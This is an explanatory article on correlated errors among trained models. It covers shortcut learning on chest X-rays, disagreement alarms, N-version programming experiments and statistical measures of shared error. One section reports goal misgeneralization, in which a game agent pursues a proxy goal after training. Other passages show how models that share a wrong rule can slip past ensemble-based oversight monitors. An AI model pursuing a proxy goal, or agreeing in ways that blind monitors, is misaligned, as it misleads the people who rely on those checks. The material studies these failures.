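# Correlated errors across trained models, and how agreement can hide a shared wrong rule

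## Models trained on the same data, and why their agreement is used as a check

Correlated error is the tendency of separately trained machine learning models to go wrong on the same inputs. Engineers who cannot check a model's answers directly often train several models and compare them. They take agreement as a sign that an answer is right, because they expect a mistake by one model to stand out against the others. This check fails if all the models have learned the same wrong rule, because they then give the same wrong answer.

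A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should give. A training run starts with a network whose internal settings, called weights, are random numbers, and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs match the labels. Two runs on the same data may differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the examples.

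The labels determine what the trained model does on the training examples and, usually, on new examples from the same source, but not what it does on other data. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on, such as a different hospital, scanner, or mix of patients. Some shifts are harmless, but others make a model much worse while it continues to produce answers as before.

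### Two rules that fit the same X-rays

A hospital might train a classifier to find collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. A lung collapses when air gets between it and the chest wall, and doctors often treat this with a chest drain, a thin tube that lets the air out and is visible on the X-ray. Suppose the hospital collected its positive examples from patients already being treated, so that every image labeled "collapsed lung" also shows a drain, and no other image does. The rules "has a collapsed lung" and "has a drain" then fit the labels equally well, and they give different answers only for patients the training data don't include.

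| Patient | In the training data? | Answer of the lung rule | Answer of the drain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain in place | Yes | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Normal lung, no drain | Yes | Healthy | Healthy |
| Collapsed lung, not yet treated | No | Collapsed | Healthy |
| Lung re-expanded, drain still in place | No | Healthy | Collapsed |

The drain is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in new conditions. Here the conditions change when the hospital moves its classifier to the emergency department, where patients arrive without drains.

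The example simplifies a real case. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing network for reading chest X-rays from a public collection of 112,120 images. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without drains, although 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test data had drains. The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). The network scored 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without, but the overall figure of 0.87 hid this gap. The patients without drains were also the ones in most danger, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill and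 a treated one is usually benign.

When more than one rule fits the data, the rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one of those rules over another. The network's design and the training procedure both contribute to this bias. Standard training tends to settle on the most conspicuous feature that fits, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2023) illustrate with the same X-ray case in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. A drain is a distinct line across the image, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be faint.

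### The disagreement alarm

An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs on the same input are combined or compared. Combining them, for instance by averaging, often improves accuracy. Comparing them allows a disagreement alarm, which flags an input when the models give different answers. In the simplest version, an engineer trains several models on the same labelled data, runs them all on each new input, and passes the input to a person if the answers differ.

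The alarm is attractive because it needs no labels once it is in use. In medicine a label takes an expert's time, and sometimes it does not exist yet. A prediction that a patient will die within 14 days, for example, can't be checked until the 14 days are over. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for such situations. It generates many slight variants of one trained model by sampling different versions of the model's last layer, and records how far the most deviant variant departs from the original on familiar data. In use, it repeats the measurement on a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the departure is larger than 90% of the recorded values. On tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data, where the model did get worse, the monitor caught the problem in 89% of trials with ten unlabelled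 slides and 99% with fifty. On heart-disease records, it caught the problem in only 69% of trials with fifty records, and results varied widely between runs.

Other alarms work one patient at a time. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) monitored a commercial program that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. They could not see inside the program, so they trained five models with different architectures to do the same job and counted how many agreed with it. The results for their 2,919 test scans were as follows.

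| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the program | 1,479 | 138 |
| The five agreed only in part | 848 | 454 |

Agreement was a useful signal, since the program was wrong in under 9% of the scans with full agreement and about 35% of those with partial agreement. But all five models agreed on 138 of its 592 errors, nearly a quarter. Most of these scans showed either very slight bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding, so the most likely explanation is that the images were hard to read. A shared wrong rule would be a worse problem, because it can cause errors across a whole class of patients, including in easy cases.

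*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) urges policymakers to consider requiring vendors of clinical AI to provide monitoring after deployment, and offers the five-model scheme as a practical way to do it. It also describes the more common deep ensemble, whose models share one architecture but start from different random weights, "causing them to learn in subtly different ways".

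Agreement is used as a check because many rules can fit the same training data. Lee and colleagues define, for any small error level ε, the set of all rules whose error on the training distribution is at most ε. These rules give nearly identical answers on data from that distribution, so no amount of such data can distinguish them, but they may differ on other data. If several training runs produce different rules from this set, any input on which they disagree is one whose answer the training data did not determine, and a person should review it. If ten models made independent errors, the chance that all ten would fail on the same patient would be tiny.

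Disagreement among models works as an alarm only if, when most of them get an input wrong, at least one gives a different answer. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if a model gets worse after a shift in the data, some rule that fits the old data must disagree with the model. The proof assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates and that the shift leaves it unchanged, so the correct rule is itself one that disagrees. This guarantees that a disagreeing rule exists somewhere in a very large set, but not that an ensemble of ten models will include it. In their practical version, the sampled variants mostly agreed with the original model, and the team had to add randomness to the sampling to get more variety.

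### Ten models and one wrong rule

Suppose the hospital now trains ten classifiers, each from a new random seed, and installs an alarm that flags any image on which they disagree. The new seeds change the initial weights and the order of the examples, but not the images, the labels or the inductive bias, and all ten models learn the drain rule. A man comes into the emergency department with chest pain from a collapsed left lung, and nobody has put in a drain yet. All ten models find no drain and return "healthy", so the alarm does not flag his image. It fails in the same way for the next untreated patient.

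An alarm based on the models' confidence would do no better. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that ordinary training makes a model's scores for each group of patients match the share of that group who were sick in the training data. Among the hospital's training patients without drains, that share is zero. Each of the ten models therefore gives the man a probability of collapse close to zero, and the ten scores barely differ. The ensemble can be worse than a single model, because people find unanimity reassuring. In the brain-scan scheme of Fang and colleagues, the radiologist is told to place more confidence in the program when the models all agree.

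The story assumes that all ten models learn to rely on the drain. Kina and Petersen's experiments make that plausible, even though the link between drain and disease was much weaker in their data than in the hospital's. In their training data, 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, and 75% of the others had none. They trained a standard network ten times. Its AUROC averaged 0.995 on test patients who fitted the pattern, but 0.23 on patients who broke it (sick without a drain, or healthy with one). Chance would give 0.5, so the network was ranking most pairs of sick and healthy patients in the wrong order. The standard deviation of the lower score across the ten runs was only 0.017. Two large pretrained image models, whose internals were kept fixed, did better on the patients who broke the pattern, scoring 0.57 and 0.64, but these scores were still far below the roughly 0.9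 that both reached on patients who fitted it.

This collection may exaggerate the effect. Kina and Petersen identified drains with an automatic detector and discarded every image with an uncertain result, which probably left drains that were unusually easy to see. On a second collection, with drain annotations from earlier work, the same kind of network scored 0.50 on the patients who broke the pattern, which is no better than chance but no longer backwards. The scores also describe whole test sets, so they do not show directly whether the ten runs misjudged the same patients. However, if two runs each rank 77% of the same pairs backwards, their errors must overlap on at least 54% of the pairs.

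The network did encode information about the disease, but the drain outweighed it in the output. When Kina and Petersen rescaled the finished network's scores separately for patients with and without drains, the AUROC for the pattern-breaking patients rose from 0.23 to 0.73. A disagreement alarm compares outputs, so information that the models encode but do not use does not help it.

Lee and colleagues tested a small ensemble on photographs of birds. In their training set, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. An ordinary ensemble of two networks got 34.8% right on its worst combination of bird and background, where guessing would get about 50%. Using some labelled test images to pick the better of two independently trained networks raised accuracy only to 36.0%. If either network had learned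 to go by the bird, this selection should have found it. An earlier method that aims at diversity got only 33.4%, but the researchers' own method, which trains two classifiers to differ on unlabelled images, reached 82.4% on the same task. The labelled data therefore did not rule out the correct rule, even though the two ordinary training runs failed to learn it.

### Goals in place of labels

Goal misgeneralization is the same problem with goals instead of labels. A system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a proxy goal that matched the intended goal in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in systems that learn from reward. In one example, a game-playing agent had always found its coin at the far end of the level, and it kept running there after the coin was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022)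 extends the definition to any learning method. Langosco and colleagues found each behaviour they demonstrated consistently across several random seeds, so retraining the agent and comparing the copies would have given little warning.

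## How often models fail together

The hope that ten models will almost never all fail on the same patient comes from multiplying their error rates, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Two models' errors are independent if learning that one got an input wrong does not change the probability that the other did too. Two such models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong on a fraction p₁p₂ of inputs. Errors are positively correlated if both models are wrong more often than that, and negatively correlated if less often.

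### Two models that are both wrong

To put a number on this, give each model an error indicator E, which is 1 on the inputs it gets wrong and 0 on the rest. The average of E₁ is p₁. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only where both models are wrong, so its average is the share of inputs on which both fail. Subtracting p₁p₂ from that share gives the covariance of the two indicators. The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)). Rearranged:

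share of inputs on which both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models must give the same answer. The formula therefore also gives the rate of false agreement, in which both models give the same wrong answer and a check for disagreement does not detect the error. With more than two possible answers, two wrong models may differ, so the formula gives only an upper limit on false agreement.

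*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of language models that judge the same claims, and adds limits based on their error rates, p₁ and p₂. Two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so the share of claims both get wrong is at most min(p₁, p₂). It is also at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, which is above zero only when the error rates add up to more than 100%.

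Take models with error rates of 10% and 5%. The product of the two square roots is about 0.065, which gives the following results.

| Error correlation ρ | Both models wrong | Share of the better model's errors that the alarm catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

The correlation cannot reach 1 in this example, because the weaker model always makes some errors that the stronger one doesn't. At ρ = 0.3, the alarm misses five times as many errors as it would if the models' errors were independent.

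### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, a computer runs them all on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. With two programs, the system can detect when they disagree. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used such a pair to control its wing flaps, and Swedish State Railways had one in Gothenburg that turned the signals red whenever the two programs disagreed. Reliability estimates for N-version systems assumed that the programs failed independently.

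*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) statistically tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read radar reflections, check fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that a common test would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

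Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Being taught in the same classroom does not explain this, since one Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times, against about two expected. The error correlation for that pair is only 0.22. When errors are rare, even a correlation this small can mean that joint failures are 150 times as frequent as they would be by chance.

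Some of these failures came from programmers sharing a wrong rule, as trained models can. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the limited precision the programs used. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for only one of the two possible arrangements. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs.

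The result started a long dispute, and the main critic was Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the originators of N-version programming. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules that keep the teams apart. He and his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own study of six programs in six languages, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

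In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the critics were counting the wrong thing, because programs can fail on the same input through different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. They added that the UCLA team had not reported how often its programs failed together. They also defended the students' programs, which failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, but conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be hard. A later NASA-led study of twenty programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

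Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. Their critics were more convincing when they argued that good testing can remove many shared faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, a report on twenty programs, identified 61 distinct faults. Fewer than 12% were correlated, and most of those were trivial enough for proper testing to catch. These figures are also counts of faults, not of joint failures.

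Majority voting still helped in Knight and Leveson's data, where combining three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.0001%. This gap matters most when requirements are strictest, as in civil aviation, where a critical system may fail only about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

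Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification and admitted 48 programs that passed 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Voting again reduced failures, from a mean of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

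### Why independent development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even when their authors have no contact. Their model starts from the failure share θ(x), the fraction of all possible programs that fail on input x. For trained models, θ(x) is the fraction of possible training runs whose models answer x wrongly.

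Pick two training runs independently. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, average this over the inputs the models will meet. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single run, and its square is the rate at which two independent runs would fail together. The variance is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally likely to cause a failure. Otherwise it is positive, and independently developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

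Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins tossed under the same condition. Each comes up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Overall, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails together with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. If the first coin comes up tails, the 0.6 condition is more likely, so the second coin is more likely to come up tails too. Similarly, one model's error is evidence that the input is hard, which makes another model's error more likely.

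The effect is much larger when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs never cause any program to fail. On each of the rest, between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together 0.003% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, more than a hundred times as often.

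The hospital's drain classifiers are an extreme case. Suppose 2% of emergency patients have an untreated collapsed lung, every training run misses all of them, and no run makes any other error. Then θ is 1 for these patients and 0 for everyone else. Any two models are both wrong on 2% of patients, rather than the 0.04% expected if their errors were independent, and any ten models are all wrong on the same 2%. The error correlation between two random runs is Var(θ) divided by E[θ](1 − E[θ]), which is 1 here.

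The model probably fits retrained networks better than it fits programmers, who may have read the same textbooks. Runs with different random seeds are independent draws from the possible training runs on a given dataset, but this only guarantees that their failures are independent on each input taken separately. Adding seeds doesn't make θ more uniform across inputs, because θ depends on the data and the training method.

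Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many extra programs a majority vote needs because of the variance. In one hypothetical case, the average failure rate was 0.02% and no input caused more than a tenth of the possible programs to fail. Getting the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion required seventeen programs, whereas five would have been enough if the programs failed independently.

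### Mixing development methods

One way around this result is to develop the versions by different methods, so that they find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own failure share, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). If one version comes from each method, the rate of joint failure is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

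A covariance now replaces the variance, and a covariance can be negative. Suppose the second coin's probability of tails is 0.6 under the conditions where the first coin's is 0.4, and 0.4 where the first coin's is 0.6. Both coins then come up tails with probability 0.24, which is lower than it would be if they were independent.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could rely on negative correlation in a real system, and suggest it may turn out to be little more than a mathematical curiosity. The covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues consider rather contrived.

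Mixing methods still has some benefit when the covariance is positive. For any input, θ_Aθ_B is never larger than the average of θ_A² and θ_B², so a mixed pair fails together no more often than same-method pairs do on average. But if method B is much less accurate than method A, a mixed pair can still fail together more often than two versions from A. Mixing can even hurt under majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues report that for some sets of three equally reliable methods, a mixed trio does worse than three versions from a single method.

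It is also hard to predict which differences will matter. Among the programs that Ron and colleagues tested, 87 pairs written by different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) report that the choice of language model seems to matter more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems, and compared the gain from majority voting with the gain expected if failures were independent. Groups of three and five programs achieved 43% and 44% of the expected gain, but groups written by a single model achieved less than 30%. The comparison treats every test of a program as equally hard, so part of the shortfall is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described.

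### The effective number of models

For more than two models, correlation can be expressed as an effective number of models, which is the number of independent models whose average would have the same variance as the average of the correlated ones.

Suppose k models have the same error rate, so that each error indicator has the same variance v, and every pair has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains k variances of size v and k(k−1) covariances of size ρv, all divided by k². This simplifies to

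v·(1 + (k−1)ρ) / k

For m independent models it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

The effective number of models falls from k to 1 as ρ rises from 0 to 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models used as judges, so their effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help. At the same correlation, five models are equivalent to 1.95 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 2.52. As k grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/ρ, about 2.56 here, and the variance of the average falls towards ρv. For random training runs, ρv equals Var(θ), the same quantity that made two independent runs fail together.

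### What correlation does to a majority vote

The case for adding voters usually rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority of an odd-numbered group is more likely to be right the larger the group is, with a probability that approaches 1. When each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time.

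Independent training runs meet Condorcet's conditions on any single input where the failure share θ(x) is below 0.5. Where θ(x) is above 0.5, the theorem works in reverse, and the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found the same reversal in their model of software. You can't tell from average accuracy which kind of input is common, as three cases with the same average show.

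| Failure share θ(x) | One model right | Majority of nine right | Majority of very many right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on every input | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| 1 on 30% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.6 on half the inputs, 0 on the rest | 70% | 63% | 50% |

Condorcet's theorem describes only the top row. In the middle row, every model has learned the same wrong rule, so voting changes nothing. In the bottom row, voting lowers accuracy because the wrong answer to hard inputs is more common but not universal, and the majority outvotes models that are right by luck.

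### The same correlations, different joint failures

The pairwise error correlations in an ensemble do not determine how often all its models fail at once. Suppose three models answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Each gets 10 wrong, and each pair shares exactly 3 errors, so every pairwise correlation is (0.03 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.22. The number of questions that all three get wrong could still be anywhere from 0 to 3.

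| | Shared errors coincide | Shared errors are spread out |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 3 questions | 0 questions |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 questions | 9 questions |
| Exactly one wrong | 21 questions | 12 questions |
| None wrong | 76 questions | 79 questions |

The effective number of models is 2.08 in both columns, but a disagreement alarm misses three errors if the shared errors coincide and none if they are spread out. A majority vote gives more wrong answers when the shared errors are spread out, nine compared with three when they coincide. Eckhardt and Lee had this kind of problem in mind when they doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how versions fail together, and they used a function of the input instead. For an alarm that needs at least one model to disagree, the rate to measure is how often all the models are wrong on the same input.

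## How shared error is measured

The simplest way to compare two models is to count how often they give the same answer. This raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error because two accurate models agree mostly by both being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions. Two models that are each wrong on 50 of 100 questions can agree about as often. If they give identical wrong answers on 40 questions and their other errors fall on different questions, they are both right on another 40. They then agree on 80 questions, but half of that agreement is on wrong answers.

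Researchers use measures that correct for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For example, two models answer 100 four-option questions, and each gets 10 wrong, including five that both get wrong. Both models are then right on 85 questions, and exactly one is wrong on the other ten. The error correlation ρ is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.44.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, look only at the questions that both models get wrong, and take the share on which the two wrong answers coincide. They compare this share with its chance level, the value expected if each model picked at random among the wrong options. A question with k options has k − 1 wrong ones, so the chance level is 1/(k − 1), or one third with four options. If the number of options varies, and p_k is the share of questions with k options,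 then

chance level = Σ p_k / (k − 1)

In one dataset, the questions had three to ten options, mostly ten, and the chance level was 0.127. On four-option questions, pairs of language models averaged about 0.60, against a chance level of 0.33.

The chance level assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Good test writers try to include an option that matches a common slip, so some agreement above chance may come from the question. On yes-or-no questions the measure is always 1 and carries no information. It also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which an engineer needs to know before relying on a disagreement alarm. Multiplying the two gives the rate of false agreement:

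false agreement = share of questions both get wrong × agreement when both are wrong

In the example, false agreement is 5% if the five shared errors are identical answers and zero if they are all different.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to find out whether image classifiers and people go wrong on the same pictures. It uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. For independent errors and accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected overlap is

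c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Error consistency is the excess overlap as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, applied to whether each model's answer is right or wrong. A value of 0 means the models' errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and 1 means they make errors on exactly the same inputs. In the example, c_obs is 0.90 and c_exp is 0.82, so κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

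Here κ equals ρ, as it always does when the models have equal error rates. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ in this case as the share of questions on which the second model would have to copy the first to produce the overlap, if it answered the rest independently. In this example, that share is 44%.

When the error rates differ, κ is closer to zero than ρ and can be misleadingly low. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model is wrong on 10 and the other is wrong on 50, including those 10. The weaker model makes every error the better one makes, but κ is only 0.20 and ρ is 0.33. If only one model makes errors, κ is 0 however many it makes, and if neither makes any, κ is undefined.

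Estimating error consistency precisely also takes a lot of data. Klein and colleagues estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing questions at random from the test set with replacement and recalculating κ. In simulations with a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test images. For the 100 questions in the example, a standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.73. When Klein and colleagues applied their method to published comparisons of vision models, many of the reported differences were not statistically significant.

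Even a high, precisely measured level of shared error does not show that two models use the same rule. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

### Counting different wrong answers as disagreement

Two models that get the same questions right and the same questions wrong have an error consistency of 1, even if they never give the same wrong answer. An alarm that flags disagreement would catch every one of those errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), a measure designed to account for differences between wrong answers. It also uses the probabilities a model assigns to the options, instead of only the option it picks.

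For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This is the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. For the chance term, let q₁ and q₂ be the average probability each model gives to the right option. CAPA assumes that independent models spread the rest evenly over the wrong options, so

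c_exp = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) × (average of 1/(k − 1) over the questions)

CAPA is then (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp), the same formula as for error consistency. If the probabilities are unavailable, the chosen option gets probability 1. With two options per question, this simpler version equals error consistency.

In the example, c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813, using chosen answers only. The measures change as follows when the models choose different wrong answers on the five questions they both miss.

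| | Same wrong answer on all five | Different wrong answers on all five |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 85% |
| Agreement when both are wrong (chance level 33%) | 100% | 0% |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Error consistency κ | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| CAPA | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Shared errors the alarm misses | 5 | 0 |

CAPA falls only to 0.20, even though the models never give the same wrong answer. It is above zero because both models are right on 85 questions, while independent models would both be right on 81. A positive CAPA therefore does not imply that two models share any wrong answers.

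The better measure of shared error depends on whether an alarm for disagreement compares the models' probabilities or only their chosen answers. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two questions with two options each. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both therefore choose the first option each time, which is right once and wrong once. Error consistency is 1.00, while CAPA, which takes the probabilities into account, is 0.21. Goel and colleagues consider 1.00 an overestimate because the models differ in confidence. But 1.00 is more useful for an alarm that compares only the chosen answers, because that alarm would never go off, even when both models are wrong.

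### Numerical answers

When answers are numbers, researchers usually correlate the models' residuals. A residual is a model's answer minus a reference value, such as the true answer or a person's rating. Kim and colleagues did this for 20 language models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, using people's ratings as the reference.

Correlation is calculated after subtracting each model's average error, so a constant error drops out. If two models rate every résumé two points too high, that shared error adds nothing to the correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found such a bias in 15 models answering back-of-the-envelope estimation questions. In their main dataset, all 15 overestimated on average. Combining the models left the bias as large as before, whereas independent biases would have shrunk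 almost fourfold.

A few extreme questions can also dominate the result. The models' average errors on each question had a pairwise correlation of 0.83, but methods less sensitive to extreme values gave 0.64 to 0.67.

### Hard questions

Some questions are harder than others, and this alone makes errors overlap, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. A positive κ or ρ is therefore not evidence of a shared wrong rule. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the measured correlation remains after allowing for difficulty. They used item response theory, a method from psychological testing, in which the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

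Φ(a_i·s_j + d_i)

Here s_j is the model's ability, d_i is higher for easier questions, a_i is how strongly the result depends on ability, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. They subtracted this probability from each actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlated what was left. On two public leaderboards, with 72 and 451 language models, the correlations were substantially smaller than those from the methods of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, and some were slightly negative.

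This correction can remove too much correlation, because it estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model misses a question because of a shared wrong rule, the question counts as hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty random forests, which combine many decision trees, seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone, but their correlation became visible once the analysis included other kinds of model and 25 artificial ones with independent errors. They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can account for any pattern of joint errors, leaving no correlation to find. For the hospital's ten drain classifiers, the correction would count untreated patients as very hard cases and hide the shared rule.

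In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the errors of two answers drawn from the same model correlated at 0.91 across questions. On any single question, the answers' deviations from the model's average were practically uncorrelated, at between −0.01 and 0.03. The two answers therefore shared most of their error, even though they were drawn independently given the question.

An alarm triggered by disagreement between models misses identical wrong answers whatever their cause, so there is no reason to correct for difficulty when predicting its miss rate. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, and finding it takes evidence from outside the group of similar models. For example, if a doctor easily sees the untreated collapsed lungs that the models miss, those images are not inherently hard. On the larger leaderboard, Jo and colleagues found that the models fell into two clusters that followed their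 developers and model families more than their accuracy or strengths by subject. They concluded that some of the dependence on that leaderboard was real, but they could not tell whether this was true of the smaller one.

### Errors in the answer key

If the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly get marked wrong and seem to share an error. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, are flawed. It distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faults in grading.

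Faulty answer keys inflate the measured correlation between models' errors (ρ) more as the models improve. Suppose 5% of questions have a faulty key that marks both models wrong, and the models' errors on the rest are independent. The measured ρ is 0.31 if each model's real error rate on the rest is 10%, 0.49 if it is 5%, and 0.83 if it is 1%. Faulty keys could therefore explain part of why Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

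Chen (2026) had to withdraw a result from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* for this reason. The study ran 67 language models from 21 providers on several benchmarks and counted the questions that all of them got wrong. If β is the share of such questions, no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. The first release reported 17 such questions among 330 from MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems. That was more than pairwise correlations predicted, and it looked like a shared blind spot.

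An audit then traced 16 of the 17 to grading errors and the other to a truncated answer. Some reference answers, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", were in a form no response could match. The corrected release, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), reports β as zero on MATH-500. The first release also reported that all models failed 10 of 79 science questions when asked without multiple-choice options, but most of those ten could not be answered without the options. At least one model correctly answered each of the 54 questions that passed a stricter screening. In the corrected results, there was only one question that every model got wrong. It came from a set of 124 from a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and independent raters judged it ambiguous.

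The correction removes the evidence that all 67 models share a blind spot on these tests. It matters less for small ensembles, because three models can all be wrong on a question that one of the other 64 gets right.

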